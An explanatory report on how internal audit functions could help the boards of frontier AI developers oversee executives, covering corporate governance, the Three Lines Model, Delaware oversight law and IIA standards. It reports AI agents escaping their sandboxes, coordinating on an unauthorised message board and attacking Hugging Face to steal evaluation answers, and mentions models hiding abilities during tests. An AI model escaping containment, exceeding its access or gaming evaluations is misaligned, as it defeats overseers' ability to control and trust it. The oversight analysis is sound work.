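# How internal audit helps boards oversee the executives of AI companies

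## What do a board, its executives and an internal audit function do?

A board of directors is the group legally responsible for directing a company. It appoints and oversees the executives, the chief executive and other senior managers who run the company day to day. Many directors serve part-time, and most of what they know about the company comes from the executives. An internal audit function is a team inside the company that checks how well the company manages its risks and reports its findings to the board instead of to the executives. Most listed companies have one, including banks, airlines and the big technology companies. Since 2022, a few researchers have argued that frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, need one too.

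### What the board decides and what it delegates

Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many large American companies, the board either manages the business itself or directs the people who do, unless the company's certificate of incorporation assigns that role to someone else. In large companies, the board directs others. The bylaws or the board determine which officers the company has, how it chooses them and how long they serve, so a chief executive's authority comes from the bylaws or the board. Some major transactions need approval from shareholders as well as the board, according to the state of Delaware's plain-language guide to its corporate law.

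A board normally keeps a fairly short list of responsibilities for itself. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, sets them out in the G20/OECD Principles of Corporate Governance (2023). The board guides strategy, reviews the annual budget and oversees large investments, acquisitions and sales of businesses. It decides what kinds of risk the company will accept, and how much. It also chooses the chief executive, monitors their performance, replaces them if necessary, and tries to tie executives' pay to the company's longer-term interests. The executives handle nearly everything else. At an AI company, that would ordinarily include deciding what to train, which tests to run on the result and when to release it, unless the board has reserved one of those decisions.

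Committees of directors do much of the board's detailed work. Delaware law allows a committee to use almost all of the board's powers, but it cannot change the bylaws or approve most matters that legally require a shareholder vote. A nomination committee looks for future directors and helps plan for the next chief executive. A remuneration committee deals with pay, and many countries call for independent directors to fill most or all of its seats. Some companies add a risk committee. The audit committee, whose members are usually independent of the executives, oversees financial reporting, the outside accountants who audit the books, and internal audit. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), a proposal for bringing established risk management to AI developers, justifies board oversight by arguing that no other body oversees the executives' decisions. Without a board, executives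 can chase short-term results and ignore the risks.

### Internal control, assurance and internal audit

An internal control is a procedure for limiting a risk. For example, an AI company might forbid its staff to release a model until the model has passed a test for whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, defines the term broadly to cover any action by executives, the board or others that manages risk and makes the company more likely to reach its objectives.

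A documented control can still fail in practice. For example, a team may run a test on an early version of the model or skip half the test to meet a launch date, or the test may measure the wrong thing. Assurance is an independent, evidence-based judgement of whether the control works as the company claims.

Internal audit supplies that judgement to the board. Under the IIA's definition, it covers governance and risk management as a whole as well as individual controls, and auditors may give advice as well as assurance. For instance, they might comment on the design of a new release policy. But they may not make the decision themselves, or give assurance on work they recently ran. Some companies also put their head of internal audit in charge of legal compliance, in which case someone else has to audit compliance.

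The chief audit executive, who heads the function, often has two reporting lines. The functional line determines who sets the auditor's mandate, budget, pay and tenure, and it runs to the board, normally through its audit committee. The administrative line runs to a senior executive and covers day-to-day administration. Auditors still deal with executives all the time. The IIA wrote in *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), a newsletter for boards, that independence "does not mean complete isolation".

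### In-house model checks and external audits

The name causes confusion because people outside corporate governance use "internal audit" for any audit that a company carries out on itself. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, separates the two meanings in *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023). ("AGI labs" are companies that set out to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks.) In the broader sense, staff might look for ways to misuse an unreleased model and report what they find to the head of research. This work is useful, but the head of research can launch the model anyway, without the board ever hearing about the findings. In the corporate sense, internal audit examines the company's risk management and reports to the board. It does this continuously, whereas an in-house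 check of a model is usually a one-off.

External auditors come from outside the company. Accounting firms such as KPMG or EY, for example, check a company's financial statements against an accounting standard. In AI, the nearest equivalent is an outside evaluator like METR, although METR does not regard itself as an auditor. It is a research organisation that has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic on realistic tasks that the models must complete on their own. Outsiders are more independent than employees, but they see less because they tend to come for a fixed period, companies hesitate to show them sensitive research, and they have little chance to learn the company's habits and unwritten rules. Schuett therefore wants companies to use both internal and external audits. An internal audit team can also hire the outsiders itself, for example to attack a model and find its weaknesses.

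### The Three Lines Model

In a large company, several departments manage risk, including legal, compliance and security. Without coordination, two teams may do the same work, or each may assume the other has done it. The IIA's Three Lines Model is a way to divide up this work.

The first line consists of the people who make the product and are responsible for managing its risks. At an AI company, that includes the team training a model. Its research lead looks for ways the model could do harm, estimates how likely and how severe they are, and reduces the risk, perhaps by training the model further on carefully chosen data or by limiting who gets access. Above the research lead, an executive such as the chief technology officer is responsible.

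The second line supports and challenges the first. A risk or compliance team drafts the testing policy, advises researchers on how to follow it, keeps count of incidents, and objects when the training team interprets a worrying result too favorably. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) on balance advised against giving this role to the technical safety, ethics or policy teams that many AI companies already have, observing that such teams rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management. Any second-line team is still part of management. It may report directly to the board, but the IIA does not count it as fully independent because its advice feeds into executives' decisions.

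Internal audit is the third line, and it checks whether the other two lines do what the company says they do. Auditors examine whether the training team ran the tests that the policy requires, whether the compliance team's objections changed anything, and whether following the policy exactly would be enough to catch the danger. They report to the board.

The lines all work at the same time, despite their numbering. The IIA treats them as roles more than departments, so a company may combine the first two in one team, but internal audit must remain separate.

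The origin of the three lines model is uncertain. According to Schuett, the first explicit mention was probably in 2003, in either a report by Britain's Financial Services Authority or a paper by Roman Kräussl. The model became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when banking supervisors started to recommend it. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model reported that their organisation followed it. It was called the "three lines of defense" until the IIA dropped "of defense" in a 2020 revision. On 8 July 2026, the IIA replaced that text with a new one aimed mainly at boards, which it publishes among its *Statements of Position*. Mims (2026) confirms in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the core structure is the same.

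### How the idea reached AI companies

When Schuett applied the model to AI in December 2022, he found no proposal detailed enough for a company to act on. Judging by public documents, he thought that internal audit teams at big technology companies often neglected the harm that AI might do to society, and that research labs such as OpenAI and DeepMind usually had no internal audit team. He called for the technology companies to include AI in their internal audits and for the labs to set up internal audit teams.

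One of his arguments was that part-time directors who depend on executives for information need "an independent ally in the company". He thought the board was worth informing because it has power over management. It can replace a chief executive who keeps putting profit before safety, block a partnership, or set up an ethics board.

*AGI labs need an internal audit function* followed in May 2023 and covered only the third line. It addressed OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, none of which appeared to have an internal audit team, and gave a blueprint for building one. In support, Schuett could point to a survey of 51 experts from AI labs, universities and civil society, 86% of whom agreed or strongly agreed that these companies should have an internal audit team.

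In 2024 Schuett revised the paper for the journal *Risk Analysis* under the title *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. He removed the blueprint and cut one of the four benefits from the earlier version, that an audit team would signal responsibility to regulators and business partners, though he still mentions this benefit in the conclusion. He still argues that frontier AI developers have to invent some of their safety methods from scratch, but can simply adopt internal audit, one of the risk governance practices that already work in other industries. He acknowledges that internal audit may not be enough, but calls it an "obvious first step".

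The revised argument starts from five problems. Models improve fairly smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular abilities can appear abruptly (other researchers dispute how real the abruptness is). Some abilities come to light only long after release. Once a model is in use, its developer cannot reliably stop it from doing harm, because users find ways around the safeguards and further training can remove them. Models also spread, since rivals reproduce them, often within a year or two, thieves may steal them, and developers cannot take back a model they have published for anyone to download.

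The fourth problem is that nobody is good at assessing these risks yet. Many are unprecedented, so there is no historical data on them, and the assessment methods seem crude compared with those used in nuclear power or aviation. The fifth is how the companies govern themselves. As far as Schuett could tell from public information in 2024, they had no board risk committee, no chief risk officer and no internal audit function.

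If the methods for assessing AI risk are still new, some of them will be flawed, and a company without internal audit has nobody whose job is to find out which ones. Internal audit does not directly address sudden capabilities or stolen models.

The first of the three benefits Schuett claims is finding practices that do not work. He describes several ways a developer's tests can mislead it. The company may never have tested for a given ability, so auditors could examine how it chooses its tests and exchange information with the rest of the industry. Laboratory results may not hold in the outside world. The people who test a model during training often built it and want it released, so auditors could sit in when they discuss the results and challenge overly optimistic interpretations. A future model might even hide its abilities during a test.

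Auditors could also check whether the company follows its safety framework, the published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The frameworks that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had at the time all included commitments to pause if safeguards fell short. A pause is very expensive, so everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are adequate.

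Second, internal audit keeps the board better informed. The chief audit executive tells directors how far to trust the chief risk officer's account of how large the risks are. Schuett thought this mattered more as boards made more of the hard decisions. By 2024, OpenAI's board could overrule executives on certain safety questions, and Anthropic's board had to approve every update to the company's framework.

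Finally, internal audit could take reports from whistleblowers. Schuett imagines an engineer who becomes convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power, and a research lead who wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to the audit team, which does not answer to the research lead, without leaking anything outside the company. The team could then take the case to the board. Schuett concedes that this is not a typical job for internal auditors, but the OECD already recommends a comparable arrangement, in which the audit committee, an ethics committee or a similar body offers employees a confidential contact point.

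Schuett also listed limitations, including the risk of capture, in which executives gain informal influence over the people auditing them. He left open how a developer should set up the function and what its daily work would be, questions his 2023 blueprint had tried to answer. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) addresses them again, drawing on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and presents internal audit as a way for developers to meet the code's commitment on allocating responsibility for systemic risk.

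## Why do boards depend on executives for information?

Many outside directors have full-time jobs elsewhere. The board of a large American company typically meets seven or eight times a year, and between meetings its members see little of the company's work. A working-paper version of *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) examines when a chief executive has reason to withhold information from such directors.

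### How a board hears about a problem

Executives usually draft the board's agenda, often with the chair, and their staff write the papers that directors read before a meeting. Directors can request more information, but they need to know what to ask for.

Suppose a researcher at an AI company sees a model try to get around its restrictions in 3 of 200 test runs. Her team lead reports that the behavior is rare. The head of research tells the chief executive that he sees no reason for a delay, and the board's papers include one line stating that the model passed its safety tests. The directors cannot ask about the three runs because they have never heard of them, even though nobody in this chain has lied.

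The researcher could write to a director herself, but she has probably never met one, and her manager decides her pay and can recommend her dismissal. If the work is confidential, she may not know whether the rules let her discuss it with the board. Executives can also go ahead with things they regard as routine without telling directors. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, has said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

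### Why companies separate proposing from approving

Relying on executives is mostly sensible, since they know the business best. *Separation of Ownership and Control*, by the economists Fama and Jensen (1983), is the classic account of why a company still needs someone above them. It breaks a decision into four steps: someone proposes it, someone approves it, someone carries it out, and someone monitors how well that person did. Fama and Jensen call proposing and carrying out "decision management", and the same people usually do both. Approving and monitoring make up "decision control".

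In a small firm, one owner can propose, approve, carry out and monitor decisions. The owner knows the business and bears the losses from bad decisions, so nobody else needs protection. The managers of a large company typically own only a small part of it, and other people bear most of the losses from their mistakes. Fama and Jensen argue that such organisations survive by separating the people who propose and carry out decisions from those who approve and monitor them. A head of research may propose and run a model's release, but should not also have the final say on whether it goes ahead or how well it went.

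Directors need to know enough about a proposal to be able to reject it. Much of the relevant knowledge is what Fama and Jensen call specific information, meaning detail that is hard to pass from one person to another. Because it is hard to pass on, large companies delegate decisions to the people who have it, and boards don't have enough of it. Fama and Jensen expected a board's most influential members to be managers, because managers have this knowledge, and expected outside directors to settle disagreements among them. This arrangement brings the information to the board, but outside directors still depend on executives for it.

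Their argument is about protecting investors' money. A dangerous AI model would also harm people with no stake in the company, which strengthens the case that the people who want to launch a model shouldn't be the ones who approve it. It also means that a board that looks after only shareholders may approve too much, however well informed it is.

### Why a chief executive may tell a strict board less

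Appointing tougher, more independent directors can leave a board less informed, as Adams and Ferreira (2007) show in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*. Boards advise executives as well as monitor them, and a chief executive who wants good advice has to share information. The board can use the same information to interfere, so a chief executive may tell a tougher board less.

Their model follows a company through one unusual decision, such as which project to pursue. The chief executive enjoys being in control and does not want quite the same project as the shareholders. The steps run in this order:

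1. Shareholders choose how independent the board will be.
2. The chief executive learns something about the options. Sometimes the board learns it too, but often only the chief executive knows, and then has to decide whether to tell.
3. The board gathers some information of its own and decides how hard to monitor. In the model, harder monitoring means a higher probability that the board can impose its own choice.
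4. If monitoring succeeds, the board picks the project. If it fails, the chief executive picks, with the board's advice.

When a chief executive shares information with the board, directors can give better advice, but they also have more reason to take control because they can now make good decisions themselves. Monitoring is easier for independent directors, whose careers do not depend on the chief executive, so they respond to good information by monitoring more.

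Suppose, for illustration, that a chief executive who stays in control gains 10 points from informed advice, and one whose board takes over loses 30. With a friendly board, disclosure raises the chance of a takeover from 10% to 20%. Silence has an expected value of −3 (10% of −30) and disclosure has a value of 2 (80% of 10, minus 20% of 30), so the chief executive discloses. With a strict board, disclosure raises the chance of a takeover from 30% to 80%. Silence has an expected value of −9 and disclosure −22, so the chief executive says as little as possible.

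Shareholders may do better with a friendlier board, because executives tell more to a board that interferes less. Adams and Ferreira conclude that rules demanding more independent directors can hurt shareholders in companies with a single board, as in the United States. The board also cannot easily solve the problem by punishing executives who withhold information, because directors spend so little time in the company that they may not know what they should have been told.

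This argument depends on the chief executive being the board's main source of information. A source that does not answer to the chief executive would lower the model's probability that only the chief executive has the important information. The chief executive's silence would then matter less often, and shareholders would lose less by choosing a strict board. *Biased Boards* (2024), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post summarising a different model, similarly predicts less friendly boards where directors can get information easily. Adams and Ferreira suggest splitting the advising and monitoring roles. Some European countries have a separate supervisory board to do the monitoring, and an audit committee can do part of that job on a single board.

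These models do not measure how much real chief executives hold back. In *Strong Managers, Weak Boards?*, Adams and Ferreira find that a chief executive's shareholding and the private benefits of running the company have opposite effects on willingness to share information with an independent board. An independent source cannot replace everything a candid chief executive provides. Directors might learn from it that a team skipped a test, but not why the chief executive thinks a rival will launch first or how the company plans to respond.

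### What makes AI companies harder to oversee

The chief executive of an AI company may not always know the important facts, although Adams and Ferreira assume that chief executives do. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandboxes, the closed computer environments meant to contain them, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were trying to steal the answers to the task OpenAI was evaluating them on. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

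*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes several chances OpenAI had to notice the problem. In late May, one team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a different team found related activity after an automated alert. On 5 July, an outage on the message board set off a security incident. The attack came on 11 July, and OpenAI needed about another week to work out what was happening. According to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI accepted in its own report that it could have prevented the breach by acting on earlier signals. It had seen models escape in late May and let the evaluation run.

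Even a completely open chief executive could not have explained this to the board in June, because nobody had yet put the facts together. So directors need both a way for bad news to get past the executives and someone who looks for it and can compare what different teams have seen.

Events can also move faster than board meetings. About six weeks passed between the first sighting and the attack, less than the usual gap between meetings, and only six days passed between the security incident and the attack. In September, agents escaped again over a weekend despite OpenAI's improvements to its safeguards. Within about a week the company had paused training for a second time, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. A director who waits for the next board papers will often learn of such decisions after executives have made them.

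Even with full access, few directors could interpret the raw evidence. OpenAI brought in three outside researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine an incident. They had six days for more than a thousand long transcripts and over a million message-board entries. This was too much to read, so they relied heavily on Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. OpenAI also limited the dates they could examine, and Jackson and Ford note that the researchers' picture of events changed greatly once they received much fuller data near the end. If specialists working full-time can misread an incident because the company has given them only part of the data, a board working from a summary is unlikely to catch the mistake.

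Boards can respond to this dependence by appointing specialists as directors. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he says he hopes to provide expertise on overseeing risk, and that he does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A specialist director can ask much better questions, but is still one person outside the daily work who depends on others for evidence.

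Secrecy adds a further difficulty. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Employees had worried for years that too many people could see sensitive work, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). OpenAI says it has since restricted access. Restricting access is a reasonable defence against spies, but it leaves fewer employees who know enough about a project to notice problems.

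### Did anyone tell OpenAI's board?

On 29 September 2026, *The New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives by email months before the agents escaped. They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that no extra safeguards followed (published by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 2026).

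A longer account in Chinese, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), adds that staff had raised concerns for months about testing. Employees said OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many daily security decisions, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

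Neither account mentions the board. The known recipients of the emails were the executives whose approach to testing the employees were questioning. It is not publicly known whether any of them passed the warning on to directors, or whether the directors heard of it in some other way.

Five people told Reuters that employees did take other security concerns, about lax controls, to OpenAI's top leaders and board. Some of the internal complaints dated from before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, but AsiaOne's text of the report does not include when employees spoke to directors or what the directors did. Some employees came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show that its security program is working.

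Executives who kept the board uninformed do not deserve all the blame. A director who hears a complaint from an engineer will normally ask the executives about it, and they may well answer that the engineer does not know the whole situation. Without someone to check the facts, the director has to decide whether to believe the engineer or the executives.

OpenAI introduced a new process for reporting safety issues internally that September (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). About two weeks later, it dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and one of those two was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. OpenAI cited repeated violations of its rules on handling information and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the incident. METR's former contact says the company told him orally that he was dismissed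 for how he had communicated with METR. The three wrote in an open letter that the affair was making colleagues "afraid to speak" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the dismissals. An employee wondering whether to report a problem cannot tell either, and may keep quiet. Later that month, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*).

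### What Delaware law expects directors to know

Delaware law allows directors to rely on others for information. Section 141(e) of its General Corporation Law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its officers, employees and board committees, so a director can rely on a safety test report without repeating the test. The protection also covers an outside expert's advice if the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence and the company chose the expert with reasonable care.

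The oversight duty limits this trust. It comes from a 1996 decision about Caremark, a health-care company that paid around $250 million after an investigation into payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf, which is called a derivative suit. The directors had known about the contracts with doctors, and experts had told them that the practices were lawful but open to challenge. They had received no report that particular employees were breaking the law. The judge, William Allen, thought the claims were weak and approved a settlement that paid shareholders nothing. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has an adequate system for reporting information to them.

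Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions by two men running an investment fraud. Its directors received regular reports on efforts against money laundering, but nobody had told them about these failures. The court ruled in the directors' favor. It held that directors are liable if they utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. Both are forms of bad faith, and a Delaware company may shield its directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for bad faith.

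For years, nearly any reporting system seemed to be enough. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that a board could still fall short. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had to recall all its products in 2015 after a listeria outbreak in which three people died. According to the shareholder's complaint, executives had received repeated reports of contamination in the preceding years, while the board heard some favorable news about food safety and none of the alarming reports. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject, and no rule requiring executives to bring it up. Blue Bell argued that it followed food regulations and that executives reported to the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead. It said food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the board had to try to oversee it directly.

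Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears most such cases first, applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not discuss it regularly. Employees' safety complaints went to a group within management that had no link to the board. After the first crash, the directors accepted the chief executive's assurances that the plane was safe. The court allowed the main claim against them to proceed, and the case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

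Executives share this duty. In a 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information about their own area and report warning signs upward. An executive who deliberately withholds a serious warning may breach a duty to the company, although a shareholder would have to find out about it before suing.

These claims rarely succeed. Allen called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. Judges dismiss most of the suits early, because shareholders have to give specific facts suggesting bad faith before they can question witnesses. Shareholders usually look for those facts in company records, which they have a legal right to inspect, but in 2025 Delaware narrowed that right mainly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. Management's staff prepare many of those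 documents, so shareholders depend on management for information much as directors do. The few suits that aren't dismissed tend to settle. One that accused Meta's directors of failing to oversee the company's compliance with a privacy order reached trial in July 2025 and settled on the second day.

A board can also satisfy the duty with a system that does not work very well. AmSouth's directors won even though their system had missed the problem. In 2022, the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to break into its customers' networks. The full board had allegedly heard nothing about cybersecurity for about two years, though it had assigned the subject to a committee. The judge called this subpar but found no bad faith. He also noted that the directors, unlike the directors in the successful cases, had not allowed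 the company to break the law, and he doubted that the duty extends to ordinary business risks.

That doubt matters for AI. Model safety looks at least as central to a frontier developer as food safety was to Blue Bell, so a board that never discussed it would be taking a legal risk. If OpenAI's directors heard the employees' security complaints, a shareholder could try to argue that the directors ignored a warning, but would need evidence that they did so knowingly. If a company skipped a test it had chosen to run but broke no law, its directors could answer that they had misjudged a business risk.

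No Delaware court appears to have decided such a case about a frontier AI developer yet. Many of the shareholder suits over AI in 2025 instead alleged that companies had exaggerated their AI to investors. Apple's shareholders, for example, sued that June over what the company had said about new AI features for Siri.

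## How does internal audit get independent information to the board?

Executives can keep a problem from directors, often without lying. They can leave it off the agenda, restrict access to the evidence, describe it as minor, report it as fixed when it isn't, or decide by themselves that the company can accept it. Internal auditors follow a regular cycle, and most of its steps make one of these harder. The profession's rulebook, the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), sets out the cycle for companies in any industry.

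The internal audit standards bind auditors more than they bind companies. They set requirements for the chief audit executive and list "essential conditions" that directors and executives need to meet for the work to succeed. If the board rejects one of these conditions, she can propose a substitute. If the board rejects that too, she should write down its reasons and show them to the outside assessor, who has to review the audit function at least every five years. A board can therefore choose to have a weak audit function, but no one can truthfully claim that the function follows the standards.

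### The charter and the right of access

An audit function starts with a charter, which the chief audit executive drafts, discusses with executives and directors, and submits to the board for approval. The charter defines what the auditors may examine, what services they provide and whom they report to. The IIA suggests that the charter also explain how auditors get access to data, staff and buildings, and expects the board and executives to make that access unrestricted.

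Suppose an auditor at an AI company asks for the raw results of a biological weapons test, and the head of research replies that they are too sensitive to share. If internal audit has a charter, she can point to a document the board has approved rather than ask for a favor as a junior colleague. If he still refuses and they can't settle the matter, the chief audit executive must take it to the board and consider whether to report the missing evidence as a finding. There may be a good security reason for the refusal, but the directors now know they have no independent check on those results. Slow replies also count as interference, so an executive can't safely stall instead of refusing.

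### Who can hire, fire and pay the auditor

Access to the board is worth little if the chief executive can dismiss the auditor who uses it. Under the standards, only the board can authorize appointing or removing the chief audit executive. If the job falls vacant, the board should appoint an interim replacement, which makes it harder for executives to leave the post empty after an awkward report.

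The chief audit executive's pay is less protected. Under the standards, the board only gives the executives "input" on her performance review and pay, so an unpopular auditor could lose her bonus even if she keeps her job. In a letter to the OECD, the IIA (2022) had proposed that boards oversee her pay as well as her appointment and reappointment. A company that wants the functional reporting line to cover pay has to go beyond the standards and follow the letter's proposal.

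The IIA warns against basing the chief audit executive's bonus mainly on feedback from the managers whose work she audits, which would reward leniency, and against basing it on the number of findings she reports, which would reward nitpicking.

Executives could also underfund internal audit. The board therefore approves its budget, and the chief audit executive must promptly tell directors how a shortfall would affect her work. NACD, an association of American company directors, advises boards to review the audit plan and budget at least once a year.

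The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) prefers that the head of internal audit report to the chief executive for day-to-day administration, because this gives her the standing to challenge other executives. It doubts her independence if she reports to a lower-ranking executive, such as the finance chief, and audits an area that executive runs. By the same logic, an auditor at an AI company shouldn't report to the chief technology officer if that officer's teams test the models. Reporting to the chief executive still leaves a conflict, since many of the most important audits concern the chief executive's own decisions. At least once a year, the head of internal audit must tell the board whether the function is still independent and describe any incident that may have compromised its independence, such as pressure to change a finding.

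### Choosing what to audit

Directors can't ask about a danger they have never heard of, so someone else has to look for it. At least once a year, the chief audit executive must assess the company's risks, with input from executives and directors, and draw up a plan of audits for the board to approve. Auditors should check management's list of the main risks themselves, and rely on it only if they have concluded that the company's risk management works. Otherwise an executive could keep a danger out of the audit plan by leaving it off that list.

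An internal audit team can't audit everything, but when its plan omits a high-risk area, the chief audit executive must tell the board why. The IIA also suggests listing the audits that the team would do next if it had more resources. Directors of an AI company might see an audit of how well models are protected from theft near the top of that list, and decide to pay for it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* proposes that the plan could cover the models, the systems around them and the way the company makes decisions.

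The board has to approve significant changes to the audit plan, so executives can't get an audit dropped without the board knowing. A yearly plan would quickly become outdated at an AI company, but auditors in a fast-changing business may revise it every quarter or even every month. If a new risk can't wait for the next board meeting, they should tell the directors immediately and get formal approval afterwards.

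### Fieldwork

Before they start, auditors choose the criteria they will judge the work against, such as a law, a contract or the company's own policy. They should write the criteria down and tell the managers, so that nobody can dispute them after seeing the result. If the company's criteria are inadequate, the auditors must find better ones in discussion with executives or the board. This is important at AI companies because they write most of their own safety rules, and a team can fully comply with a policy that is too weak.

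Auditors then collect evidence. The IIA treats information as more reliable if auditors obtain it directly or from an independent source, and if other evidence corroborates it. In the earlier example of 3 worrying test runs that directors never heard about, an auditor would review all 200 runs and talk to the researcher.

The standards require auditors' records to be complete enough for another competent auditor to repeat the work and reach the same results. An executive who disagrees with a finding then has to challenge the evidence and can't dismiss the finding as one person's opinion. The standards also presume that auditors are biased about any work they ran in the previous 12 months, which limits how soon a company can have its own safety researchers audit their former teams.

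Sometimes the facts are scattered across teams rather than withheld, as they were before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The chief audit executive must look for patterns across separate audits and report them to the board. An audit function with access to every team's records might have connected the early sightings, but only if it had happened to be looking in the six weeks before the attack.

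### Findings and management's response

A finding is a gap between what should happen and what does. Auditors try to identify its root cause, estimate how likely it is to do damage and how much, and rank it against their other findings. They also rate the whole area they audited, perhaps from satisfactory to unsatisfactory. The ranking helps directors notice serious problems that they could otherwise overlook in a long report. The chief audit executive decides how to rank findings before any particular audit, so managers can't easily persuade auditors to call a serious finding minor. For AI, though, estimates of likelihood will often be guesses, and executives may reasonably contest them.

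Managers discuss the findings with the auditors before the report is final. This gives them a chance to apply pressure, but it also catches mistakes, since managers often know the work better than the auditors. If the two sides still disagree, the auditors don't have to change the report without a valid reason. Each side can attach a statement to the report, so directors can read both positions. Fixing the problems is still management's job, but the auditors must record in the report who is responsible for each fix and when it is due.

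### Private meetings, follow-up and escalation

Even a well-protected auditor may hold back when the chief executive is in the room. The IIA therefore wants directors to meet the chief audit executive without executives present at least once a year, and preferably every quarter. NACD recommends making these sessions part of audit committee meetings. Holding them regularly has an advantage over meeting on request, because the request itself would alert the chief executive.

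She should normally tell executives about the sessions, but not if, for example, the subject is an executive's misconduct. If the concern is about the board's chair, she should take it to the whole board.

After the report, auditors must check whether managers have made the promised changes. They ask about progress, record what is overdue, and test the more important fixes themselves. Otherwise, executives could tell the board for years that the changes were under way.

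Executives may also understand a finding and decide to accept the risk, which can be sensible if the risk is within the board's limit. If the chief audit executive thinks management has accepted more risk than that, she must raise it with senior executives, and then with the board if they don't resolve it. She may reach the same conclusion when managers keep missing their deadlines, since endless delay amounts to accepting the risk. The IIA recommends recording who accepted the risk, why, and when they discussed it.

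This works best if the board has set a limit. If directors have never discussed how large a chance of model theft they would tolerate, the auditor has to guess, and the chief executive can say that the auditor guessed wrong.

Escalating a problem to the board can delay a product's release. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Schuett thinks it plausible that internal auditors would have found flaws in some of its methods, and that a board investigation could have delayed the release by further weeks or months. He argues that such a delay might have benefited both the company and society, but executives racing a competitor may disagree.

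Internal audit's findings normally go no further than the board. Auditors may not give confidential information to unauthorized people unless they have a legal or professional duty to do so. If the directors read the report and do nothing, internal audit has no power to make them act.

### An invented audit

In this invented example, an AI company's policy requires staff to finish dangerous-capability tests before every release. Management has told the board that staff completed all the required tests in the past year. The audit plan includes a check of this control.

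The company made 40 releases that year, including updates to existing models, and the auditors pick 12 at random. For each one, they compare the test result's date in the testing system with the date the model went online. In three cases, the team finished testing two, five and nine days after the release.

The team tested a fourth model on time. The policy requires extra safeguards for any model that correctly answers at least 20% of a set of difficult virology questions, and this model scored 24%. Two days later, someone on the research team raised the threshold to 25%, and the company released the model without the safeguards. The auditors find nothing wrong with the other eight releases.

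Management's statement to the board was literally true, since staff had completed every test. The auditors trace the statement to a spreadsheet where the compliance team marks tests as complete without entering a date. Nobody meant to deceive the directors, but the directors naturally assumed that the tests had come first.

The auditors identify two root causes. The release system doesn't check whether a test result exists, and the policy has no rule about who may change a threshold. They rate the late tests as high risk and the threshold change as critical, although it happened only once. A late test can still reveal a danger within days, but raising the threshold turned a warning into a pass, so nobody had any reason to look again. The auditors' overall rating is "unsatisfactory".

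The head of research accepts the finding about late tests and promises that by the end of March the release system will block any model without a test result. He rejects the finding about the threshold, because several of the questions were faulty and he considers 25% the correct figure. The auditors reply that he may be right, but that the people who wanted to release the model changed the threshold after seeing its score, and nobody independent reviewed the change. They recommend that an outside specialist repeat the test, and that the company switch on the extra safeguards until then.

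The chief executive refuses. Customers are already using the model, and the safeguards would block some legitimate biology research. The board has decided that the company should not release any model above the threshold without safeguards, so the chief audit executive tells him she thinks he is exceeding the board's limit. He doesn't change his mind, so she takes the matter to the audit committee with both positions in writing.

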